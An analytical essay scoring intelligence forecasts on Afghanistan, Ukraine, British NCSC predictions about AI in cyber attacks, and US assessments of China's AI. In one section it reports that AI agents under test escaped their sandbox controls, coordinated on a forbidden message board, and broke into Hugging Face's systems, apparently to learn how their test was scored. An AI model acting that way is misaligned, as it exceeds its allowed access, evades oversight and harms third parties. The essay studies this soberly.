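The CIA's May forecast came true, although the agency had expected the collapse to follow the American departure. Less than a month after making it, the CIA issued another report, on the prospects for "a Complete Taliban Takeover Within Two Years". The two reports do not strictly conflict, since the Taliban could topple the government before controlling the whole country. But an official who read both could reasonably have concluded that there was more time than the first suggested.

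The DIA did worse, repeatedly saying that Kabul would hold, even in a June report in which it saw a risk of Afghan forces collapsing in key provinces. An official familiar with the intelligence said the agency focused on military and tactical questions and did not explore how the government might collapse. A senior administration official said it had "bought into some of the myths" about an army the United States had trained. The administration official had an obvious interest in blaming the agencies, but the DIA's forecasts are consistent with the criticism.

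The agencies were also losing sources. As American troops closed outlying bases, they took intelligence collectors with them, and the CIA stopped its annual district-by-district assessments. Better sources might not have been enough, however, because even senior Afghan officials expected the government to last longer than it did. In July the DIA reported that Afghanistan's vice president expected the government to fall in October and that the foreign minister expected it to fall in September.

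Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thinks forecasters should have measured the Afghan government's survival from April, when Biden announced the withdrawal, because from then on the Taliban knew they would win. Measured that way, the government lasted four months. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete, since the special inspector general for Afghanistan found that the Afghan government did not believe the Americans would leave, as Myers (2022) reported in *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds*. The announcement may have affected soldiers in the provinces sooner than it affected the government's leaders.

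The Afghan government's dependence on American money was well known. A policy analyst who worked for the inspector general told TRT World, in *What Afghanistan reveals about America's unfinished wars*, that 60% of reconstruction spending went to security, and that 91% of that went to sustaining the army and police. The government had been losing territory steadily since 2015, and *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, disputes the popular claim that those forces collapsed in 11 days.

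### The agencies' defence

William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the agencies had described "very troubling trend lines" but could not have predicted the day Ghani would flee. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called their work "fundamentally accurate" about the Taliban's trajectory. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the CIA had also reported in July that the government had lost control of the roads into Kabul and that its viability was in serious jeopardy.

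This is a fair defence of the direction of the estimates but not of their timing, which mattered more to the people planning the withdrawal. They planned to withdraw most troops quickly while a well-staffed embassy kept issuing visas for weeks or months, which made sense only if the government survived for a while. When the government fell, thousands of troops had to return to run an evacuation, during which a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghan civilians.

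Some critics blame the officials who received the estimates. A 2024 review by House Republicans concluded that the administration had enough information to plan for a collapse, according to TRT World's *US Republicans report blames Biden admin for catastrophic Afghanistan exit*. Democrats said the review cherry-picked its evidence. But a sensible planner would prepare for an early collapse even if the chance of one were, say, 20%. A senior State Department official told the investigators that nobody had ever discussed what would happen "when the Taliban come over the wall".

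### The invasion warning and the forecast for Kyiv

Six months later the same agencies correctly warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. On 11 February 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Russia could invade at any time and urged Americans in Ukraine to leave within 48 hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. ramps up Ukraine warning, says Russia may invade any day* (2022). The White House added that it did not know whether Vladimir Putin had made a final decision. Russia invaded on 24 February. Officials called the amount of intelligence they had released, and the speed at which they released it, unprecedented, according to Jones's *Out of the Shadows* (2026), a US Army War College monograph.

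The forecasts of what would happen next were badly wrong. On 2 and 3 February General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told lawmakers in closed briefings that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, with losses of 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* quotes congressional sources for these figures. They are not strictly an intelligence estimate, because Milley was a military adviser, but the agencies' view was similar. In May, Senator Angus King reminded intelligence chiefs of testimony that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and the war would last two weeks, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-960*. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the DIA, agreed that this had been "grossly wrong".

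Forecasting Russia's invasion and forecasting Ukraine's response required different kinds of evidence. Satellite images could show troops gathering at the border, and a small group of people in Moscow knew the plan. Ukraine's response depended on millions of people, many of whom could not have known what they would do until the invasion began.

### What went wrong in judging Ukraine and Russia

Officials have given several explanations. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in March 2022, Berrier said he had thought the Ukrainians were less ready than they should have been, and so had questioned their will to fight (*ATA SSCI Transcript 10 March 2022*, 2022). He called this "a bad assessment on my part". Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, said at the same hearing that the agencies had expected strong Ukrainian resistance but had not foreseen the Russian army's problems.

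By May, Berrier was distinguishing the will to fight from the capacity to fight. He told the U.S. Senate's armed services committee that there had never been a joint assessment that the Ukrainians lacked the will. Analysts had doubted their capacity to stop a force as large as Russia's. King replied that there had been no assessment that they had the will, either. Berrier then conceded that will had been "everything" in the war. If so, leaving it out of the forecast was a serious mistake.

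There was plenty of evidence before the invasion that Ukrainians would resist. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists for eight years. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) reports that American intelligence had seen private polls showing strong support for resistance, and that civilians in Kharkiv, near the Russian border, were learning to shoot. The agencies also knew that Russian troops had low morale and too few experienced sergeants. Robert Ashley, a former DIA director, said he was surprised by how these weaknesses added up once the army tried even simple operations.

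Sue Gordon, formerly the second-ranking official at ODNI, suggested that analysts had relied too much on counting Russia's weapons. The Russian army had not directly fought a major land war since the 1980s, so many of its claimed abilities were untested. In November 2024 Berrier's successor, Jeffrey Kruse, still emphasised Ukrainian will most, but he also listed misjudgements of Russian equipment, training and communication, as reported in Breaking Defense's *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed 'will to fight' analysis* (2024). Will to fight therefore explains only part of the error, much of which was about whether the Russian army could use what it had.

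One outcome can't prove the odds were wrong. Russia sent teams to capture or kill President Volodymyr Zelensky, and if they had succeeded, the 72-hour forecast might have looked accurate. But the forecasters had assumed a far more competent army than Russia's, which failed to gain control of the air or secure its own battlefield communications.

The mistaken prediction that Ukraine would fall quickly could have made a fall more likely by delaying aid. Senator Tom Cotton, who called the agencies' work before the invasion the best he had seen in seven years on the intelligence committee, said pessimism might have made leaders reluctant to send weapons that Russia could capture within hours. King thought a better forecast would have led to earlier help.

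### Comparing the two errors

The agencies overestimated how long the Afghan government would last and underestimated how long Ukraine would hold out, so no single correction, such as adding a few months to every estimate, would have fixed both errors.

In both wars, the agencies overrated the side with the more impressive equipment. The Afghan army had American vehicles and artillery, and the Russian army had missiles and aircraft. Analysts could reduce this error by giving equipment less weight until they have evidence that an army is able and willing to use it. It is unclear how much less weight to give it. These cases are famous because the estimates failed, and the better-equipped side often wins.

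The fall of Kabul may also have influenced the forecast for Kyiv. Weeks before the invasion, someone at a private briefing for intelligence officials asked whether Zelensky would turn out to be a Churchill or a Ghani. An ally's sudden collapse six months earlier would have been hard for analysts to forget, though the question doesn't show that they overcorrected.

The Afghan government was losing its main foreign backer, while Ukraine received far more foreign help after the invasion than before. Most of that help arrived too late to explain why Kyiv survived the first week of the invasion. Ukraine's survival also depended less heavily on one ally than Afghanistan's had. Ukraine was still fighting in May 2026, although the latest American defence budget request contained no support for it, according to *King to Hegseth* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2026).

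### Reforms since 2022

In 2022 Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines set up a working group under the National Intelligence Council to find better ways to judge the will to fight, as the Washington Examiner reported in *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) developed its own method, which draws on all types of intelligence, and by late 2024 had applied it to several militaries, including China's. DIA director Jeffrey Kruse did not reveal any conclusions, and without published forecasts, outsiders cannot tell whether the method works.

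White (2024), in *Blind Spots*, a National Intelligence University paper, argues that better methods will not prevent more failures. White believes that both the writers and the users of intelligence focus on weapons and foreign leaders' intentions and pay too little attention to soldiers and local populations, and that only institutional reform would change this focus. The Ukrainian case partly supports White, because the agencies already had polls and reports of poor Russian morale but gave them too little weight.

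More evidence on Afghanistan should follow. Congress's Afghanistan War Commission is seeking the release of government records and is due to deliver its final report in August 2027. A separate Pentagon panel announced in August 2026 that it had found undisclosed classified files about the airport bombing, according to Khaama Press' *ISIS Kabul Airport Attack Anniversary* (2026), but it has set no date for its findings.

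### How far the lessons apply to AI programmes and rules

A contested research programme has some of the same weaknesses as a government at war. Researchers and investors may leave because they expect their peers to leave. The programme may depend on foreign suppliers. Its budget and computers are easier to measure than its managers' ability to use them, and the people who have to carry out its plans may not support them, as happened with the failed Soviet computer network. The government making the estimate may also be putting pressure on the programme, as the United States does by controlling chip exports to China.

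How well a regulation works also depends on whether companies expect it to last. A company that thinks a government will soon repeal an AI law has little reason to spend money on complying with it. If most companies think so, the law may achieve very little even if it isn't repealed.

But an AI laboratory or law is less likely to collapse suddenly than the government in Kabul was, and it is harder to say when one has failed. A laboratory has no front line, and an opponent usually cannot end its work quickly. It can lose half its staff and carry on under a new name, and researchers who leave can use what they know to start again elsewhere. A law can remain in force long after officials stop enforcing it.

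Analysts of AI also have some advantages. They can test a company's new models every few months, whereas the Russian army went decades without a comparable test. Legislatures and courts often announce when they will vote or rule on a regulation. But analysts are still tempted to count equipment, because chip purchases are among the few things outsiders can estimate about a foreign AI programme.

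## Britain's published forecasts of AI in cyber attacks, 2024 and 2025

In January 2024 and May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published forecasts of how AI would change cyber attacks. Unlike most public intelligence estimates of AI, these forecasts use an official probability yardstick and give dates. Most of those that outsiders can score have been right so far, but few were risky. The boldest was that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In July 2026, AI agents carried out what looks like such an attack, though they were part of a test by the American company OpenAI and no hostile state or criminal gang was involved.

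### The two assessments

The NCSC is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that helps organisations defend their computers. Its analysts combine secret intelligence with academic research and information from companies. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 paper, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The government did not publish the secret evidence behind the conclusions, and neither paper includes confidence ratings.

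The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) looked two years ahead, and its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) looked ahead to 2027. The table gives both reports' main judgements, with the official probability terms in quotation marks.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and impact of attacks | "Almost certainly" both rise over two years | "Almost certainly" more frequent and intense threats |
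| New kinds of attack | To 2025, AI improves existing methods (no term given) | "Highly likely" that AI improves existing methods and does not create new ones, to 2027 |
| Who gains | Sophisticated uses "highly likely" limited to groups with data, expertise and money; novices "almost certainly" gain a lot in simple operations | "Highly likely" that more states and other groups get AI tools for intrusions |
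| Ransomware | AI "likely" contributes to the global threat over two years | No separate forecast |
| Time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | Already falling; AI "highly likely" to make patching in time harder | Down to days; AI "almost certainly" shortens it further |
| Advanced and automated attacks | More advanced uses of AI "unlikely" before 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 |
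| Defence | AI will offset some of the threat (no term given) | "Almost certainly" a divide between systems that keep pace and many that do not; "remote chance" that everyone has AI for defence by 2027 |

These dates are ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, so in early December 2026 such a forecast has either four weeks or almost 13 months left to come true.

### From phishing to software flaws

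In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Its head at the time, Lindy Cameron, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in an NCSC press release. By 2025 the NCSC's analysts thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws.

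This was probably the best judgement in either paper, because it singled out one use of AI over several others and could easily have been wrong. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reported that Cameron's successor, Richard Horne, said in June 2026 that frontier models had shown how effective they were at finding vulnerabilities. Flaws that researchers found with AI led to one of the year's biggest security emergencies, described below.

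The analysts also changed how they dealt with surprises. In 2024 they assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years, but did not say what would count as one, so anyone defending a failed forecast could have claimed that a breakthrough had voided it. In 2025 they dropped the assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on the British yardstick means a 55–75% chance.

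That warning was honest, but it applied more to some forecasts than to others. A surprise in AI would most probably make attacks easier, so it could hardly disprove the forecast that attacks would increase. It could, however, disprove the forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely, which depended on AI not improving too quickly.

### Whether attacks increased

Counting attacks is the most direct test of the 2024 forecast about volume. The NCSC's own annual figures do not rise steadily.

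| Year to August | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The 2024 figures come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, the 2025 figures from Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*, and the 2026 figures from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Someone scoring the forecast in August 2025 could have cited a doubling of serious incidents as evidence that it was correct, but a year later the same count was lower than at the start.

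The last drop is hard to interpret. In April 2026 Horne said the number of incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. But at the previous year's rate of 17 nationally significant incidents a month, the NCSC would have passed 80 by the end of January. Either Horne meant a different count or the NCSC later classified incidents differently. The figures also depend on which victims ask for help.

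Surveys avoid that last problem, but they don't show a clear rise either. The government's survey for 2025–26 found that 43% of British businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the year before, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. But the survey counts affected businesses rather than attacks, so a firm that received ten times as many malicious emails as before would still count once.

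The NCSC's forecast is hard to check mainly because it was a claim about cause, a problem that better counts would not solve. The NCSC said AI would increase attacks, which could be true even if the total fell, because the total might have been lower still without AI. Nobody can observe what that number would have been. The 2024 paper proposed a simpler test, that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. By that logic, the fall in 2026 would suggest that attackers were getting less out of AI, which hardly anyone believes.

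The ransomware forecast has the same weakness. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The NCSC judged that AI would "likely contribute" to the global threat, but its press release said that it "will contribute". In the British survey, ransomware fell to 1%, after 3% in each of the two previous years. But British companies also suffered very damaging cyber attacks in 2025, including one that severely disrupted the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Neither fact shows how much AI contributed, and British figures cannot show whether a global forecast was right.

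In the same press release, the National Crime Agency made a much clearer forecast. It thought another kind of cyber crime was unlikely to replace ransomware in 2024. This was an easy forecast to make, but anyone could check it because it specified an event and a date. At the end of 2024 the NCSC still considered ransomware the "most immediate and disruptive" threat to critical infrastructure, according to TRT World's *UK facing increased hostile activity in cyberspace, security official warns*.

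### Who gained most

A table in the NCSC's 2024 paper estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. Unskilled criminals and activists would get a "significant uplift (from low base)" in social engineering. Highly capable states would be best placed to use AI in advanced operations, such as making malware that can evade detection. No group would get more than minimal help with moving between machines inside a network.

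The table usefully made separate predictions for different attackers, but its scale was confusing. It ran from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift", so plain "uplift" meant more than "moderate uplift". For states' malware, the analysts gave a likelihood, "realistic possibility of uplift", instead of a size.

A proper test would compare similar attackers with and without AI. That is impossible with real criminals, so the best substitute is what AI companies see on their own services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use of AI was writing malware or other attack tools, which about 67% of the accounts had done.

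These figures suggest the NCSC was right to shift its attention away from social engineering in 2025. They are weaker evidence that the 2024 table was wrong, because a request for a phishing email looks much like a request for an ordinary one, and Anthropic may catch fewer of the people who ask for them. The figures also show what attackers tried to do with AI, not how much it improved their attacks.

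The 2025 forecast that more groups would gain access to AI tools is probably right, since both criminals and states have been using them. But checking it properly would require a list of which groups already had such tools in May 2025, and the NCSC did not publish one.

### The PHP flaws

Scoring the forecast about exploitation times would mean measuring the days between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack on it, then comparing the typical figure for similar flaws in 2025 and 2027. The NCSC did not say which flaws it meant, or whether "days" described the average or the fastest cases.

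PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and other organisations temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

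Attackers therefore needed at most five days after the fixes appeared. That matches the "days" the NCSC described in May 2025 but does not show that the time has shortened. The early leak makes it unclear when to start counting, and the attackers may not have used AI.

The NCSC's own warnings may have helped to prevent mass attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws to British organisations. In one 2025 forecast, the NCSC's analysts allowed for such effects by assuming that defences lagged or did not change. On that assumption, they saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027. Stating the assumption was sensible, but assessing the forecast now requires a judgement about whether defences did lag.

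### Attacks with people still in charge

The NCSC wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". It expected those attackers to keep automating individual parts of an attack.

For about a year, the evidence supported the forecasts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the NCSC's review of the year to August 2025 found that attackers had used AI to automate some stages of attacks and to run fully automated spear-phishing campaigns, which send deceptive messages to chosen people. Ukrainian authorities identified malware called LameHug, linked to the Russian hacking group APT28, that used a language model to generate its commands. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the work,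 but people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The attacks also grew in scale. ITPro reported that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. One group could hardly have done this by hand. But "support" suggests that people were still running the campaign, so the report doesn't contradict the forecast.

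### The Hugging Face break-in

In *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, said it had found an intruder in part of its production systems. It said an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasted this with earlier attacks, in which AI had written code, written phishing emails or automated single tasks.

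Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, summarises the company's account. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems to get around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

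Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. The researchers had so much material that they relied on AI to analyse most of it, and they warn that it was often unreliable. The exact numbers are therefore less certain than the main finding that the agents organised the attack themselves.

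Whether this proves the NCSC wrong depends on how one reads the forecast. The attack was fully automated in the most important sense, since "No human directed the attack", according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). It was also end to end, from the escape to the theft of code. It was probably advanced, because the agents used a previously unknown flaw, although the exposed credentials made their work easier.

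The first half of the forecast can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals. No criminal gang could have copied the attack that month, because OpenAI's staff had given the agents hacking tasks and a great deal of computing power, and the model that did most of the work was not available to outsiders. This defence is less convincing for the second half, in which the analysts wrote that skilled people would *need* to stay involved. That was a claim about what AI could do without them, and the agents showed that it was false.

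The case also exposed a gap in the NCSC's list of attackers. Its 2024 table covered states, companies that sell hacking tools to them, criminals and activists, but not companies that cause attacks by accident. In 2025 the analysts expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. In July 2026 a private company accidentally caused the most advanced automated attack on public record.

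Even if the attack counts as a miss, one miss does not show that the odds were badly wrong, since "unlikely" means 25–35% on the British yardstick. The analysts gave full automation a substantial chance in May 2025, when no publicly known attack had come close to it. The yardstick was designed to keep readers from taking "unlikely" to mean "don't worry about it".

### The scorecard

| Forecast | What would count as true | Score in December 2026 |
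|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI "almost certainly" raises the volume and impact of attacks | More and worse attacks than there would have been without AI | Unscorable; the official counts rose and then fell |
| 2024: AI "almost certainly" makes reconnaissance and social engineering more effective | Attackers fool more people for the same effort | Probably right, but no direct measure |
| 2024: more advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 | No documented advanced use during 2024 | Apparently right, over only 11 months |
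| 2024: AI "likely" contributes to ransomware | Attacks that AI made possible or worse | Unscorable without evidence about individual attacks |
| 2025: AI "highly likely" improves existing methods and does not create new ones | No new class of attack by 2027 | Right so far |
| 2025: the biggest development is "highly likely" finding and exploiting flaws | It matters more than other uses of AI in attacks | Right so far |
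| 2025: exploitation times "almost certainly" shorten | A shorter typical time for similar flaws | Too early; the PHP case fits "days" |
| 2025: "almost certainly" a digital divide | A measured and lasting gap in defences | Too vague; much the same was true before AI |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 | No such attack in the period | Wrong about what AI can do; still open for states and criminals |

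The score for new kinds of attack relies on the NCSC's own evidence. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the uses of AI the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. The NCSC has an interest in how its own forecast is scored, but the details of the Hugging Face attack support its evidence. Although the agents in that attack were a new kind of attacker, they got in with exposed credentials and software flaws, as human intruders often do.

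The break-in also complicates the NCSC's picture of a digital divide in which well-resourced organisations keep up. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and had access to the best models. But the models' safeguards blocked it from using them to help analyse the attack, so it had to switch to GLM, a Chinese model.

### Why the "almost certain" forecasts say little

After the second paper came out, ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* said that many of the NCSC's 2024 predictions had come true. That is fair, but most of them were hard to get wrong. Attackers were already using AI in January 2024, the models were improving and criminals were unlikely to give them up, so anyone who followed the news could have forecast that AI would help attackers more in two years' time.

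Scoring such forecasts together with harder ones can hide a serious miss. Suppose the NCSC made four forecasts of direction at 97.5%, the middle of the range for "almost certain", and all four came true. Each has a Brier score of (0.975 − 1)², or about 0.0006. Now add the automation forecast at 30% and count it as a miss, with a score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The average is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.0006 + 0.49}{5} \approx 0.10$$

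The score of 0.10 is better than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to everything, but the forecaster put the only uncertain event on the wrong side of 50%. The four easy forecasts can't show whether the forecaster could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't, because all four happened.

The NCSC's layout made the problem worse. Five of the six key judgements at the front of the 2025 paper contain the words "almost certainly", but the forecast about full automation appears only in the body. An official who read just the first page would have missed that forecast, which is the most testable in the paper and the one that has come closest to failing.

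The agency could have learned more by giving separate probabilities for a few specific events, each with a deadline. For example, it might have estimated the chance that a criminal group would use unsupervised AI agents to break into a company by the end of 2026, and the chance that a state would. After the Hugging Face incident, nobody would have had to argue about which attackers the forecast covered.

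### The forecasts for 2028

The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028. In his June 2026 speech, Horne cited its "latest assessment" that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI by then against known flaws in the older technology that runs Britain's critical infrastructure. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, the agency also forecast in its November annual review that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, and that Russia and China were "highly likely" to use AI more routinely in their operations.

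The ransomware forecast improves on the 2024 version because it names a kind of target and a specific event. But techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* soon changed its "highly likely" to "likely". RUSI, the think tank that hosted Horne's speech, made the same change to the June forecast in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The two terms cover separate ranges on the British yardstick, so the reworded versions are different forecasts. RUSI also added that the attacks would be "at scale", which makes the forecast harder to fulfil.

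The NCSC has been careless too. In its press release for the 2025 paper, it said that AI developers would "almost certainly" put speed ahead of security, whereas the analysts had written only that "there is a risk" of this. At the launch of the November review, Horne spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. That phrase is not on the yardstick, so readers have to guess the odds, much as they did with "serious possibility" in 1951.

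Scoring the new ransomware forecast will require a definition of "AI-powered". Malware like LameHug contacts a language model while it runs, so investigators can find evidence of this in its code. Counting only such malware would make the forecast fairly demanding. If the term also covers malware that a criminal wrote with AI's help, the forecast may already have come true without anyone being able to prove it, because that malware may look like any other.

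## The US annual threat assessments on China and AI leadership

The American agencies make their most regular public statements about AI in the annual threat assessment, and these are much less specific than the British cyber forecasts. The assessment mentioned AI only a few times in 2023 and gave it its own heading by 2026, but its claims about China's AI became harder to check over the same period. The most prominent claim is that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but the agencies have not published the odds of China achieving that goal.

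### From one technology among many to a "defining technology"

The 2023 edition used information available by 18 January of that year, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ODNI named AI and biotechnology as fields moving faster than governments and companies could set rules for them. The edition's technology chapter did not mention generative AI, which produces text and images. A year later, ODNI warned that AI could lead to rampant deepfakes, new computer viruses and new chemical weapons, but it still covered AI in a short section alongside stealth materials and synthetic biology.

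Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the later editions and is the source of the 2025 quotations in this table.

| Edition | AI in general | China's AI | Aim for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of several "new technologies" | "Rapidly expanding and improving" | None in the chapters on China and technology |
| 2024 | Moving "into its industrial age" | Companies "already world leaders" in some uses, such as image recognition | None in the chapters on China and technology |
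| 2025 | Russia's battlefield use, especially against drones | A "multifaceted, national-level strategy" | Become the "most influential AI power" |
| 2026 | "A defining technology for the 21st century" | "The most capable competitor" | Displace the United States as "the global AI leader" |

The 2026 edition, published on 18 March, covers AI and quantum computing immediately after threats to the American homeland and before armed conflict. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, calls this a structural shift in how the United States frames technological rivalry. The order is weaker evidence that the threat itself has changed, because the contents also reflect the government's priorities. The 2023 and 2024 editions had sections on climate change and digital repression, and the 2026 edition has neither.

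The assessments gave the subject more prominence without adding detail. In 2023 the agencies reported that China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128. They also cited a forecast that China's share of the world's chip-making capacity would rise from 11% in 2019 to 18% in 2025. In 2024 they projected that China would make 40% of all 28-nanometre chips, an older type, by 2025. Anyone with industry data can check those claims. The only figure about China in the 2026 passage on AI is the year 2030.

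The description of China as the "most capable competitor" is also very hard to get wrong, because it would be true whether China were a month or three years behind the United States, provided no third country was closer.

### A goal is not a forecast

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced the goal in 2017, when it published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2025 threat assessment said that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States, which was an estimate of whether the strategy existed. In 2026 ODNI wrote that China "aims to" displace the United States, without giving a probability.

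The middle of the American range for "almost certainly" is 97%. China plainly has a strategy, so the 2025 judgement gets a Brier score of (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009, which is almost perfect. The score will be the same whether China leads the world in 2030 or has fallen ten years behind, because only evidence that China never had the aim could prove the judgement wrong.

The agencies have handled space technology better, because they made a forecast that can be scored against what happens. In 2023 they reported China's "intent to match or surpass the United States by 2045", which is the same sort of statement. But in the next sentence they forecast that China "probably" would reach world-class status in all but a few areas of space technology by 2030, and they repeated this in 2024. If "probably" means 67.5%, the middle of its range, the forecast will score 0.11 if it comes true and 0.46 if it doesn't,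 though people may disagree about what "world-class" means.

Reports of intentions can still be valuable when the intentions are secret. In 2026 the agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". An invasion that year would not prove this wrong either, since leaders can change their plans. But China does not publish its war plans, so the judgement gave readers information they could not have looked up.

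Readers can easily mistake China's AI goal for a prediction. When the 2025 edition came out, Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, listed the goal in the same sentence as China's ability to hit the United States with conventional weapons. The CIA made a similar mistake in the 1960s, when it treated Soviet scientists' hopes for a national computer network as a project well under way.

### Three forecasts that could be scored

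The agencies would have to define leadership before they could turn the goal into a forecast. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a framework for assessing US competitiveness in AI. According to GAO, success depends on many factors, including investment, talent, regulation and computing infrastructure. A country can be ahead on some of these and behind on others, so people would probably disagree about whether a single forecast about "leadership" had come true. The table lists three possible narrower forecasts.

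| Forecast | How to settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On 31 December 2030, the highest-scoring public model will come from a company based in China | An independent index named in advance | Companies may be holding back stronger models |
| On 31 December 2028, the best Chinese model will score at least as high as the best American model did six months earlier | The same test for both countries | Another test might give a different answer |
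| During 2030, people outside both countries will use Chinese models more than American ones | A usage measure chosen in advance | Models that people run on their own computers are hard to count |

Each forecast needs a probability. A government might plan very differently if the agencies gave the first forecast a 10% chance rather than 60%, but "aims to" is compatible with either figure. The second forecast would let outsiders start scoring two years before the goal's deadline.

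The third matters because China might lead in using AI without making the best models. ODNI wrote in 2026 that China was driving adoption "at scale", at home and abroad. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that China wants AI to reach 70% penetration across its economy by 2027, while the United States has focused more on building the next generation of models. The council cites census figures showing that 38% of American businesses in the information sector use AI, but only 13% in manufacturing and 8% in transportation.

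The 70% target could provide an even earlier test. The agencies would have to define "penetration" and find a survey that Chinese officials don't control, because otherwise China would be judging its own progress.

### What the assessments leave out

The chapters on China and technology in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions do not estimate how far China trails the United States in AI, although outside researchers publish estimates of the gap, measured in months. The agencies' usual reluctance to compare foreign capabilities with American ones cannot fully explain the omission, because they compared the two countries' supercomputers in 2023 and wrote in 2024 that China rivalled the United States in DNA-sequencing equipment.

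Those chapters also give no timeline for much more capable AI. A modest one could resemble the 2026 passage on quantum computing. There the agencies named a milestone, a quantum computer that can break current encryption, and stated that no country had built one. They called the timeframe for moving to quantum computing unclear and listed the obstacles. They named no equivalent milestone for AI, such as a system that can do most AI research without people.

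In the 2026 assessment, the agencies addressed loss of human control only as advice, writing that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and that military and intelligence uses of AI needed careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy. They did not say how likely a loss of control was, or what it might look like. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human directing them. Although an accident at an American company arguably falls outside a survey mostly of foreign threats, the agencies had raised the subject themselves, and the assessment was meant to cover the coming year.

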